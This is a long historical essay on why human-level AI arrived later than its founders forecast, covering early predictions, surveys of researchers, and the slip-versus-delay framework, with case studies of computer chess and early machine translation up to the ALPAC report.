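# Why thinking machines came later than predicted: computing power, entrenched paradigms and funding in the history of AI

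## What was predicted, and what counts as a delay

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science in which researchers try to make machines do things that people do by thinking, such as proving theorems, playing chess, translating a letter or recognising a face. The name dates from 1956, when John McCarthy, then a young mathematician, gathered about ten researchers for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire. Several of the field's founders expected to see human-level AI, a machine that can do nearly all the intellectual work a person can, and some predicted when it would arrive, usually ten to thirty years ahead. Those dates fell in the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, and all of them passed without such a machine.

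People have offered four explanations for the gap: the computers were too slow, researchers clung to approaches that did not work, funders stopped paying, or the problems were harder than they looked. If the computers were too slow, the researchers of 1965 could have done little about it, but if they clung to a bad approach or ran out of money, better decisions would have produced the results sooner.

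### Two approaches, and the winters

Symbolic AI programs a machine with symbols, rules and logic. To make it recognise a handwritten 7, a programmer describes what a 7 looks like: a bar across the top and a slanting stroke below. A neural network is a program of simple connected units that learns the strengths of its connections (the weights) from examples. The programmer gives it thousands of handwritten digits labelled with the right answers, without describing a 7. This approach, also called connectionism, was prominent in the work on cybernetics and automata from which AI emerged, but the field's most decorated founders preferred symbolic AI. The historian Thomas Haigh points out in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a column in Communications of the ACM, that Marvin Minsky, Herbert Simon, Allen Newell and McCarthy, who all took the symbolic side, were four of the first ten winners of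 the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science.

The historian of science Thomas Kuhn used the word paradigm for the methods, model problems and standards that a research community takes for granted. Paradigms are useful because researchers make little progress if they keep reopening first principles. A paradigm is entrenched when jobs, grants, textbooks and reputations keep it dominant beyond what its results justify.

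An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and belief in it fall sharply. In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) traces the phrase to a 1984 panel discussion, held during a commercial boom, at which the AI researcher Drew McDermott urged his colleagues to discipline themselves to prevent one. Historians agree that an AI winter came in the late 1980s. Many accounts add an earlier one from 1974 to 1980, but Haigh disputes this.

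### The forecasts of 1950 to 1970

Alan Turing's 1950 forecast was cautious compared with those that followed. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, summarise his estimate as a 30 per cent pass rate by 2000. That was fifty years away, and a machine could fool three judges in ten without being able to do any human job.

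Simon went further in a 1957 talk, saying that machines already thought, learned and created, and that in "a visible future" they would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. He gave dates only for narrower results, predicting that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion (it took forty) and would write music that critics took seriously.

In his best-known sentence, from 1960, Simon forecast that twenty years later machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". The sentence is part of an argument about comparative advantage, the principle that each party should specialise in what it does relatively best, even if one party is better at everything. For example, a surgeon who types faster than any secretary still does well to employ one. Simon was not predicting a world without human labour, though people quote him as if he were. He expected people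 to keep the jobs in which the machines' lead was smallest: work in rough physical surroundings, some kinds of unscripted problem solving, and services that depend on meeting face to face.

Muehlhauser infers from this passage that Simon may not have had human-level AI in mind. This seems to understate Simon's forecast, because comparative advantage explains who will do a job, not who could do it. Simon himself distinguished what machines would be able to do "technologically" from what people would go on doing "economically". Other remarks of his from 1960, quoted in the Communications of the ACM column, support this reading. He expected that the technical means to replace every human function in organisations would exist in "much less than 25 years", and that the brain's problem-solving powers would be duplicated within a decade. So Simon forecast machines with roughly human abilities by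 the early 1980s, but did not forecast that people would have nothing left to do.

I. J. Good, a mathematician and wartime codebreaker, is the most instructive of the early forecasters because he kept revising his date. In 1959 he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which puts it between about 1972 and 1989. The guess assumed success within a century, which he thought more likely than not. Good (1962) argued that the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would then cost many times as much, but one with a baby Newton's would cost only a little more than that, and once educated it could design its own successor. He expected all this in 1978, at a cost of about 500 million dollars, give or take a factor of ten. In 1965 he said only that a machine far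 beyond any human intellect was more likely than not before 2000. By 1970 his estimate was 1994, plus or minus ten years, which was 15 years later than the central date he gave in 1959.

Minsky, who led the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote in 1961 that machines might surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". He was 33 at the time and lived until 2016. In 1967 he predicted more firmly that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm" and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, his deadline was in the 1990s.

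The most extravagant forecast of the period was probably never made. In a November 1970 Life magazine article about Shakey, a mobile robot at Stanford, Brad Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being would exist "in from three to eight years". Minsky denied it at once and wrote a long rebuttal, and in an interview published in 1997 he said the quotation was made up. Muehlhauser gives further reasons to distrust the article. Bert Raphael, who had spent much time with Darrach, said that the team never demonstrated anything for him. The article also misspells the robot's name, calls Turing "Ronald", and suggests that the robot, which could barely get down a straight corridor, might lay plank bridges on the moon. Muehlhauser did not find a copy of the rebuttal, so what Minsky did expect in 1970 remains uncertain. His 1967 statement is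 better evidence because he published it under his own name, and it is also optimistic.

Some prominent researchers doubted the predictions at the time. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had been at Dartmouth, said on a panel in 1961 that the hardware would probably arrive within a decade, but that nobody knew how to design a computer that works naturally with patterns and vague similarities. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Laboratories, heard McCarthy and Minsky make their case on the same panel and told them he was not at all converted. When Minsky offered to bet on what a properly programmed computer could eventually do, Pierce asked whether he would live long enough to collect. Two years later, Shannon wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

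### What researchers expected in 1972

A handful of quotations cannot settle what a field believed, and for the period before 1972 there is no survey to set beside them. The first came from Donald Michie, who ran the machine intelligence department at Edinburgh. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, shows from archives that Michie first tried his questionnaire on the guests of a small conference on Lake Como in June 1972 and then sent it out more widely. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported the results for British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. One question asked how many years would pass before a computing system showed intelligence at the adult human level. Michie printed the answers only as a graph, but the numbers appear in *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a short post on behalf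 of Kaj Sotala:

| Years until human-level AI | Respondents | Share of 63 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 10 | 1 | 2% |
| 20 | 16 | 25% |
| 50 | 20 | 32% |
| More than 50 | 26 | 41% |

Sources disagree about how many people answered. Michie wrote sixty-seven, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, a page by a research group that collects evidence on AI forecasts, repeats the number. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, has sixty-three. Both figures are probably right. The counts add up to 63, and so do the percentages that Muehlhauser gives: 27 per cent for twenty years or less, 32 per cent for twenty to fifty, 42 per cent for more than fifty. Seventeen people out of 67 would be 25 per cent, whereas seventeen out of 63 is 27. The likeliest reading is that Michie polled 67 people and that four of them skipped this question. (The 42 should be 41, apparently a rounding slip.)

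The median respondent chose fifty years, or 2022. Grace notes that this is a longer wait than the median in almost every later survey up to 2015. The comparison is rough because the form offered no option between twenty and fifty years. Even so, the answers differ clearly from the famous quotations. In 1970 Darrach reported that Minsky's colleagues thought three to eight years was a little wishful and commonly said fifteen. In the survey two years later, one respondent in 63 chose ten years or less, and nearly three quarters chose fifty or more.

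The survey cannot show how optimistic researchers were in 1960. By 1972 they had had sixteen years in which to be disappointed. *Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973), which also polled experts around this time, described machines as "still remote" from human thought. The evidence for earlier years is thinner. Most early papers in the field gave no timetable, as Muehlhauser found, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to publish one. Simon and Minsky were eminent and outspoken, but we don't know that they spoke for most researchers even then.

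### Always twenty years away

A standing joke holds that human-level AI is always about twenty years off. Armstrong and Sotala tested it against a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with human-comparable abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint where the forecaster gave a range and the median where a source reported many opinions, then counted the years between forecast and target. The target was 16 to 25 years ahead in 21 of 62 expert predictions (34 per cent) and 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39 per cent). The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala found little support for a rival joke, that forecasters schedule AI for just before their own deaths, since only 12 of 55 predictions came within five years of the forecaster's life expectancy.

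Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts have no visible advantage in predicting when human-level AI will arrive. They argue that people develop good judgement where they get prompt feedback, and forecasters of human-level AI get none for decades. They also distinguish grind, which is work of a known kind, from insight. Project managers predict fairly well how long grind will take, but hardly anyone tries to predict when a mathematician will have the insight needed to prove a famous conjecture. A forecast that extrapolates the speed of computers treats AI as grind, which is sound only if AI requires no new insight.

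The conclusion is stronger than the data support. Muehlhauser sorted a later version of the collection, with 65 individual forecasts, and found that about 70 per cent came from three small circles: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, and people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The organisation that commissioned the search had ties to the two later circles, so a search that started from machine-learning researchers might have turned up quite different dates. The method also counts a survey as one forecast, so Michie's survey of 63 people has the same weight as one enthusiast's prediction.

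AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* finds another fault in comparing failed forecasts with the whole collection. Failed forecasts will be shorter than forecasts in general even if people's forecasting habits never change, because short forecasts can fail sooner. For example, if people in every decade divide their forecasts evenly between ten, twenty and thirty years, then of the forecasts made in 2000, only the ten-year ones could have failed by 2012. So if the failed forecasts resemble the whole collection, habits must have changed. The same page reports that all six public statements from before 1980 fell below the collection's overall median of thirty years. If habits had not changed, the probability of this would be one half to the sixth power, or 1.6 per cent. Early public forecasters were therefore probably more optimistic than later ones, while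 Michie's respondents were not. The twenty-year habit is real among people who choose to publish a date, but it is poor evidence about everyone else.

### Slip and delay

A failed forecast may reflect the forecaster's judgment rather than the quality of the research, so this report distinguishes between slip and delay. The slip is the time between the date forecast for a result and the date it arrived. The delay is how much later the result arrived than it could have if people had made different choices about research or funding.

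Suppose that in 1960 someone forecasts a program that reads handwriting by 1970, and that the program arrives in 1995. The slip is 25 years. Suppose also that the job needs a computer which no laboratory could have obtained before 1988, and that from 1988 to 1995 everyone with such a computer pursued a method that could not succeed, although a workable one was in print. Then the delay is seven years. The other eighteen are the forecaster's error, and no decision in the laboratory would have removed them. If F is the forecast date, E the earliest feasible date and A the date of arrival, then

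A − F = (E − F) + (A − E),

or slip = forecasting error + delay. With the right method in use from the start, the program would have come in 1988, with a slip of eighteen years and no delay whatever. The reverse can happen too. Had the forecast been 1995, it would have come true to the year and concealed a delay of seven.

F and A are usually on record. E is an estimate about a history that did not happen, and the disagreement is about its value. It depends partly on how much extra money one allows. Money could shorten the wait for computing power, but only with very large increases in spending. If the price of computing halves every two years, ten times the budget buys a given machine between six and seven years early, and a hundred times the budget buys it about thirteen years early.

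The binding constraint at a given time is the shortage (of computing power, data, ideas or money) whose removal would have sped up the work. This constraint can change. In the handwriting example, it was computing power until 1988, after which faster machines would have made no difference.

### Four explanations, and what would count as evidence

The first candidate is computing power. The programs may have needed more computation than any machine of the day could supply at an affordable price. The best evidence for this would be an old method that begins to work on faster machines with no new ideas added. In 1984 Minsky and his fellow AI researcher Roger Schank argued that this had happened with expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as rules. They said the techniques were mostly twenty years old and had become practical because computing had become cheap. Evidence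 against the explanation would be a later method that runs well on the old hardware. In 1961 Minsky thought it possible, though he doubted it, that an IBM 704 with a larger memory could match a person in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone is about 2.9 million times faster than that machine.

The second account is that entrenched paradigms kept researchers working on approaches that no longer justified the effort. This is easy to claim in hindsight, because some neglected idea always succeeds in the end. To support the claim, one needs a rival approach that already existed, could have run on the computers of the time, and lacked people or money for reasons other than its results.

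The third candidate explanation is that sponsors withdrew funding before the work could succeed. The dates of the cuts help to test this. The explanation is more plausible if progress on a problem stopped where funding was cut and continued where it was kept, and less plausible if well-funded groups got stuck at the same point.

The remaining explanation is that people misjudged the difficulty. The problems were harder than they looked, and no choice open to people at the time would have made them easy. In 2006 McCarthy said that the Dartmouth workshop had fallen short of his hopes mainly because AI was harder than he and his colleagues had thought. Michie had already suggested in 1973 how clever people could make such a mistake. He observed that everyone is a grandmaster at walking through a room and picking things up, but the skill seems simple because it is unconscious. This explanation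 can fit any failure after the fact, so it needs positive support, such as evidence that several well-funded groups with different methods all stalled, or a list of sub-problems that nobody had written down when the forecast was made.

Computing power and misjudged difficulty are easy to confuse, since a forecaster who underestimates the computation required has also misjudged the difficulty. One way to separate them is to ask whether a vastly faster machine would have helped the researchers of the time. It would not have helped with a puzzle of McCarthy's that appears in Michie's article. Two opposite corner squares are removed from a chessboard, and the problem is to decide whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two adjacent squares, can cover the 62 squares that remain. A program that tries arrangements one after another runs into the combinatorial explosion, the exponential growth in the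 number of possibilities as a problem gets larger, and on a big enough board no computer will ever finish. Someone who notices the colours of the squares can solve the puzzle without a computer. Opposite corners have the same colour, so the board now has 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and because every domino covers one of each, the dominoes cannot cover the board.

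## Chess: a ten-year forecast that took forty

Herbert Simon made his chess forecast in a banquet speech in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957. The published text, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be world chess champion "unless the rules bar it from competition". IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the reigning champion, in a six-game match in 1997, thirty years after the forecast's 1967 deadline.

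The wait was a little longer by the stricter test of superhuman play. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to go from beginner to superhuman play. No program played chess before the 1950s, so programs must have reached superhuman play some years after the Kasparov match.

### Why the founders chose chess

In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) conceded that the problem might have no practical importance, but he hoped that solving it would act as "a wedge" for attacking similar, more important problems.

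Simon and Newell had a theory of why a computer might play chess well. They distinguished well-structured problems, which can be stated in numbers and solved by a known procedure, from ill-structured ones, such as drafting a sick-leave policy, for which managers rely on judgement. Chess has exact rules and an exact goal, but no feasible procedure finds the best move, so a good player needs judgement too. Simon and Newell believed that judgement consists of heuristics, or rules of thumb for deciding what to consider, and that they had begun to program these. Simon admitted that the evidence was thin, in passages reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020). One computer played a fair game of checkers (draughts), and several could play chess at a basic level.

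In a 1983 account that Muehlhauser quotes, Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck recalled that the young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s thought a few great principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour. The researchers expected to isolate these principles in chess as easily as anywhere else and then apply them to other work. Feigenbaum and McCorduck added that evidence against this view was already obvious, since some brilliant chess players are otherwise unexceptional and plenty of brilliant people play mediocre chess.

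### The arithmetic of looking ahead

A chess program of Shannon's kind looks ahead by trying its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on. At a chosen depth it stops and scores each position with a formula that counts, among other things, the pieces each side has left. It then works backwards, assuming each side will choose its best move.

Looking further ahead in chess causes a combinatorial explosion in the number of positions. Chess programmers count in half-moves, each a single move by one player. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so there are 35 × 35 = 1,225 positions two half-moves ahead and 35 to the power n at n half-moves. Shannon assumed 30 legal moves, or about a thousand possibilities for each pair of moves. Hsu (2013), in *Shannon's 1950 chess paper*, puts the total for a game of forty such pairs at 10 to the power 120 variations.

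Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. In the chapter *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998), a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that the number of move sequences chess machines could explore grew ten-million-fold between 1956 and 1997. Dividing Deep Blue's speed by that factor gives an indirect estimate of about 20 positions a second for a 1956 machine.

Alpha-beta pruning lets a program reach the same answer while examining far fewer positions, because once the program finds one reply that refutes a move, it can drop that move without examining the other replies. If it always tries the best moves first, it examines only about twice the square root of the original number of positions, so it can search nearly twice as deep in the same time.

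| Half-moves ahead | Positions | At 20 a second | At 200 million a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, every position | 1.5 million | 21 hours | under 0.01 seconds |
| 8, every position | 2.25 trillion | 3,600 years | 3 hours |
| 14, every position | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 6.6 trillion years | 660,000 years |
| 4, ideal pruning | 2,449 | 2 minutes | 0.00001 seconds |
| 8, ideal pruning | 3 million | 42 hours | 0.015 seconds |
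| 14, ideal pruning | 129 billion | 200 years | 11 minutes |

A player in a serious tournament has about three minutes per move. In that time, a 1950s machine could look only a little more than four half-moves ahead, even with ideal pruning. Deep Blue could look about thirteen half-moves ahead with ideal pruning and fewer than seven without any.

### Picking moves or searching them all

Shannon described two kinds of program. Type A searches every move to a fixed depth, while Type B searches only the plausible moves and follows forcing lines further. He expected Type A to be slow and weak, and preferred Type B.

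Another reason Simon preferred selective search was that he wanted to explain how people think. The IEEE Computer Society's biographical page *Herbert A. Simon* contrasts his two chess programs, which modelled humans' highly selective search, with the later machines Deep Thought and HiTech, which used massive computing power to make up for a lack of chess knowledge.

Selective programs were the most popular kind until the 1970s, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*. Programs that searched every move then overtook them, because computers had become fast enough and pruning efficient enough. Programmers had also found it difficult to identify implausible moves, and their programs made mistakes when they discarded moves, according to Chess Programming Wiki's *Type A Strategy*. For example, a program that discards moves that look absurd will miss a queen sacrifice that leads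 to checkmate three moves later.

Computers became faster in the same years that chess programs changed method, so the strength gained from the method alone is hard to isolate. But Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories did measure the effect of searching deeper. In the late 1970s he played versions of his chess machine Belle against each other in twenty-game matches, with one version searching a half-move deeper than its opponent. The version that searched three half-moves ahead scored four points out of twenty against the version that searched four half-moves ahead.

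Chess players measure strength in Elo ratings. A beginner has a rating of about 800, and Kasparov had about 2850. A player rated 200 points above an opponent scores about 75% against them. In Thompson's matches, searching one half-move deeper added about 250 points, which implies that doubling a machine's speed added about 100, though the gains tapered off above 2000. Matches between copies of one program may also exaggerate such gains. By the early 1980s Belle was searching eight half-moves ahead and playing at about 2300, the level of a human master. Thompson estimated that a machine searching twelve or thirteen half-moves ahead could compete for the world title.

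Loyalty to human-like, selective search can hardly have held chess back by decades. The rival method, full search, had been in print since 1950, but it was no better on the early machines. To search eight half-moves in three minutes, even with ideal pruning, a program needed roughly a thousand times the speed of a 1950s machine. Moravec's data show computing power per dollar rising a thousandfold every twenty years, so machines would have reached that speed in the late 1970s. Shallower full searches became practical earlier, so programmers may have stayed with selective search a few years too long.

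### Dreyfus's critique and the reply

Two years before Simon's deadline, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that AI research as a whole was on the wrong track. Dreyfus taught at MIT, and his brother Stuart worked at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California. According to Brey (2001), RAND recruited Hubert through this connection to evaluate the AI work that Newell and Simon led.

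In the resulting paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) found the same pattern of early success on easy tasks and then unexpected difficulty in game playing, problem solving and translation. In 1956 a group at Los Alamos wrote a chess program that beat a weak player on a reduced six-by-six board. The next year, a program for the IBM 704 played two passable amateur games. In 1958 Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw described a more elaborate program, and wrote that fulfilling Simon's forecasts required only "moderate extrapolation" from existing programs. In October 1960 their program lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice. Dreyfus wrote that the only improvement in nine years was that a machine now played poorly on a full-sized board.

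Dreyfus began his explanation with a record of a player thinking aloud. The player notices that an opposing rook has no defender, then works through the moves that might exploit this. Dreyfus called the second activity "counting out" and granted that computers could do it. But by Newell, Shaw and Simon's own estimate, a person considers fewer than a hundred positions before moving, so the player cannot have noticed the rook by checking everything. Dreyfus argued that players "zero in" on a promising area through a vague awareness of the whole board, and that nobody had shown this to be fast unconscious counting. He asked why, if it were, the player would switch to slow conscious counting just when the position became interesting.

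Programmers hoped that heuristics could replace zeroing in. Dreyfus replied that the terms in such rules depend on one another. For example, whether a piece is in danger depends on what defends it, who is ahead, and whether capturing it allows a forced checkmate. But to judge those things, a program must already know which pieces are in danger. A crude definition of danger makes the program play crudely, and one that includes everything relevant sends it into a loop. Dreyfus therefore put chess among the activities that digital computers could manage only to a small extent, and in which significant progress would require an entirely different sort of machine.

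Dreyfus was right about the programs of 1965. He was also right that nobody had heuristics that could choose moves as a master does, and the later failure of selective search supports this. He noted in a footnote that programs without heuristics had equalled or beaten programs with them wherever anyone had compared the two, in chess, checkers and logic.

He did not consider that a machine might win just by examining enough positions. People don't play chess by examining billions of positions, but a machine that did might still play well. He didn't estimate how many positions good play would require, and the few numbers he gave were unreliable. He wrote that in checkers a program could explore all possibilities as many as twenty moves deep. With seven legal moves a turn, that is about 80 quadrillion positions, which would take some 2,500 years to examine at a million a second.

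Seymour Papert, a colleague of Marvin Minsky's at MIT, attacked this weakness in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He complained that Dreyfus's theory of computation had no number between "twenty" and "enormous". Even if a task was beyond the machines of the 1950s, a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do better. Papert also thought the early programs were probably full of undiscovered errors, since they had played so few games. He expected the main obstacles to mildly intelligent robots to be money and a shortage of skilled people, rather than any limit in principle.

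By then Dreyfus had also lost badly to a new chess program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, in a 1967 game that Papert arranged. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game under Dreyfus's remark that no chess program could play even amateur chess. Dreyfus protested, correctly, that he had been describing the facts of 1965, but he had also claimed that chess was largely beyond the reach of digital computers.

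Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus was largely correct about the AI of the 1960s. He complains that researchers hardly answered Dreyfus and often misrepresented him when they did. He also reads Dreyfus charitably, taking "digital computer" to mean one programmed with the symbolic methods of the day. Even on this reading, Dreyfus was wrong about chess, because Deep Blue was a digital computer that searched explicitly and scored positions by explicit rules.

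### Faster machines and better programs

Chess programs rose from a rating of about 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997. Moravec credits a handful of good ideas found by trial and error, stored openings and endings, careful tuning of position scores, and "especially" the ten-million-fold increase in searching. That increase amounts to 23 doublings. At Thompson's figure of 100 points per doubling, it would add 2,300 points, more than the whole rise of 1,900. The gain per doubling tapers at higher levels, but the increase in searching could still account for most of the rise.

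Programming also contributed a lot. In a search fourteen half-moves deep, ideal pruning reduces the work by a factor of about 30 billion, far more than the gain from forty years of faster hardware. The two gains multiply, and a machine needed both. Programmers had the idea of pruning by about 1960 but waited decades for machines fast enough to search deeply with it.

An amateur experiment from 2020 shows how much room for better programming remained. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a post on the forum LessWrong, is named after the situation in which computers are already powerful enough for a task but the programs are not yet good enough. To imitate slower computers, the experimenter limited how many positions Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016, could search. The program played about 10,000 matches against slowed-down copies of itself and against older programs with known ratings. The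 experimenter then matched each search limit to a processor speed and a year.

When limited to 68 million instructions per second (MIPS), Stockfish played at Kasparov's level. A desktop computer with a 100 MHz Intel 486 processor, on sale in 1994, ran at about 70 MIPS, so with the programs of 2016, an ordinary desktop could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did. At most, Stockfish's advantage over the programs of earlier years was equivalent to slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or 100 to 1,000 times as much computation. The advantage was smaller on the oldest machines, which are too slow for any program to play well.

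Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain*, rates Deep Blue's specialized chess chips as equal to a general-purpose computer of 3 million MIPS. That is about 44,000 times what Stockfish needed, though the comparison is loose because converting the chips' performance into MIPS involves guesswork.

The 1994 date is probably somewhat early. The experimenter gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, which was almost unheard of on a 486, but thought this made a difference of less than a year. Old processors also searched fewer positions per MIPS: about 20 for a 150 MHz Pentium, compared with 47 for a modern chip. (The post swaps these two figures.) Correcting for this moves the date later by about another eighteen months.

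A rich laboratory could have had the computing power sooner than a desktop owner. By Moravec's account, a machine of about 1 MIPS cost $10 million in the mid-1960s, $1 million in the 1970s and $100,000 in the early 1980s. If price rises in step with speed, the 68 MIPS that Stockfish needed would have cost about $7 million in the early 1980s and nearly $70 million a few years earlier. In 1967 it would have cost $680 million, and nobody knew how to build such a computer. On a 1-MIPS machine, Stockfish would have run at about a seventieth of the speed it needed, which is roughly six halvings. Tests of another modern program, Houdini 3, suggest that six halvings at this level lower a program's rating by about 1,050 points. That would leave Stockfish near 1800, the strength of a decent club player, so Simon's date was out of reach even with a program from half a century later.

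The early 1980s is the earliest defensible date, and it assumes that someone then could have written Stockfish, which is unlikely. A reader who commented on the experiment described the advances since Deep Blue as many small, chess-specific tricks, such as better opening libraries and finer tuning of the scores. Programmers need fast computers to find such tricks, because they do it by playing huge numbers of test games. Together, the tricks make a large difference. In a follow-up test, *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, the 1990s program Rebel 6 ran on a modern computer and lost all 1,000 of its games to Stockfish.

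Chess also had no shortage of sponsors. Moravec describes it as the major visible exception to a long period in which AI researchers worked on cheap, slow machines, because its prestige attracted large computer companies and designers of special hardware. More money would still have helped, since at the 1980s pace of progress, ten times the budget saved about five years.

Deep Blue did not give researchers the way into other problems that Shannon had hoped chess would provide. Its chess chips could only be used for chess, and its general-purpose processors provided only about a thousand MIPS. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, later cited the victory as an example of computation beating built-in human knowledge.

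Computing power was the main limit on chess programs for most of the forty years. More money and an earlier move to full search might have brought the victory forward by about five years, but most of the thirty-year delay was due to Simon's forecasting error.

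## Machine translation and speech recognition: from written rules to statistics

Unlike the rules of chess, the rules of a language have never been fully written down, but the first researchers in machine translation hoped to write down enough of them for a computer to use. Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, suggested machine translation in 1947, and his 1949 memorandum started the field. The first public demonstration came in 1954.

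### The 1954 demonstration

On 7 January 1954, IBM and Georgetown University showed journalists in New York a computer that translated Russian into English. An operator who knew no Russian entered about sixty sentences, mostly on chemistry, and the machine printed translations such as "We transmit thoughts by means of speech." The New York Times put the story on its front page.

Hutchins, in *The first public demonstration of machine translation*, reconstructs the program from its designers' papers. The dictionary had 250 entries (words, stems and endings), each with at most two English equivalents. The program used six rules to choose between equivalents and put the words in order. For example, the Russian stem *ugl-* can mean coal or angle. Its entry carried a code that made the program check the next entry, which in the word *ugla* is the ending *-a*. The code on *-a* meant "take the second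 equivalent", so the program chose "angle". Another rule then translated the ending as "of" and moved it to the front, giving "of angle".

The linguist Paul Garvin wrote the dictionary to fit sentences that he and the project's leader, Leon Dostert, had already chosen. None of the sentences was a question or contained a negative or a subordinate clause. Some of the coding worked only because it was contrived. The Russian verb in "The science of oxygen compounds constitutes an important section of chemistry" can mean "appears" or "constitutes", and the program chose by checking the word just before it. That word is "compounds", although the subject is "science", so Garvin gave "compounds" the code that produced the right answer. The program could have handled more chemistry sentences of the same few patterns, but Hutchins sees no way to extend it to general text.

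Dostert called the demonstration a "Kitty Hawk", after the Wright brothers' first flights, and said nobody could yet feed in a Russian book and get an English one out. But he forecast that electronic translation might be an accomplished fact in important fields of several languages in five years, perhaps three. He thought 100 rules would be enough for 20,000 words. Cuthbert Hurd of IBM expected a special translating machine within three to five years.

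Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, estimated that the equivalent of three full-time researchers worked on machine translation worldwide in 1952, with spending of about $10,000. By 1958 there were between 200 and 250, and spending was about $3 million.

### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher and logician, became the first paid researcher in machine translation in 1951, at MIT. In late 1958 he toured the American laboratories and concluded that fully automatic translation of a human translator's quality was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether". Researchers had quickly solved many problems and believed that few remained, but he thought they had solved only the easy ones.

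Bar-Hillel (1960) based his case in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* on a very short story. Little John is looking for his toy box and finally finds it. "The box was in the pen." John is very happy.

"Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure where small children play. Most languages have different words for the two, so a translator has to choose. When a sentence says that a toy box is in the pen, any English speaker immediately chooses the playpen, knowing that a toy box is too big to fit in a writing pen and small enough to fit in a playpen. Grammar does not help, because both meanings are nouns and either can follow "in the". Looking at the nearby words is not enough either, because "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words but need different meanings of "pen". Dictionaries and grammars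 do not record facts about what fits inside what, so a program that has nothing else can get the sentence right only by luck or by a special rule that fails on the next example.

Weaver had argued in his memorandum that a program could determine any word's meaning by looking at enough words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel replied that this worked only for intelligent readers, who also use their own knowledge.

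Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually responded that someone should give the machine the knowledge. He thought this hopeless, because it would need a universal encyclopaedia, and even that would not be enough. A person who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on without end. People infer such facts when they need them, but nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine do the same.

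He also warned against measuring progress by the share of words a program gets right. If a program settles the meaning of sixteen words in a twenty-word sentence but leaves three possible meanings for each of the other four, the sentence still has 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 possible readings. The last four words may take many times the effort of the first sixteen.

Bar-Hillel admitted that he did not know how often such sentences occur, and that a whole scientific article might contain none. His argument therefore shows that a program without knowledge of the world will make some mistakes, but not that its translations will be useless. He concluded that machines should produce drafts and people should be paid to correct them.

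Bar-Hillel's claim that no "imaginable" program could choose the right meaning of "pen" was too strong, because he considered only programs whose knowledge people had written in by hand. He came close to seeing the alternative when he wrote, in his survey of the laboratories, that machines would never produce consistently good translations unless they could learn. But he had no method for making them learn, and in the same survey he dismissed the collection of word statistics as largely a leftover from an intellectual fashion of the early 1950s.

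### What the ALPAC committee found

In 1964 the three main American sponsors of machine translation, the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation, paid for a review by the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). John Pierce of Bell Laboratories, the sceptic from the 1961 panel, chaired it. The committee's report, *Language and Machines*, published by the National Academy of Sciences in 1966, concluded that no machine had translated general scientific text without human help, and that none would soon. In 1962, after eight years of work, the Georgetown group still needed people to correct its output, and the corrected translation took slightly longer and cost more than an ordinary human one.

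The committee printed four systems' translations of the same Russian article on space biology. One system gave several translations for many words, such as "onion/bow", and another translated the Russian for "guinea pigs" as "maritime piglets". The committee said the sentences from 1954 were easier to read.

It also cited tests in which people read the same Russian documents in a human translation, in raw machine output, and in machine output corrected by an editor. The table shows how much worse readers did with the two machine versions than with the human translation.

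| Text | Accuracy | Reading speed | Comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, raw output | 10% lower | 21% slower | 29% lower |
| Physics, corrected output | 3% lower | 11% slower | 13% lower |
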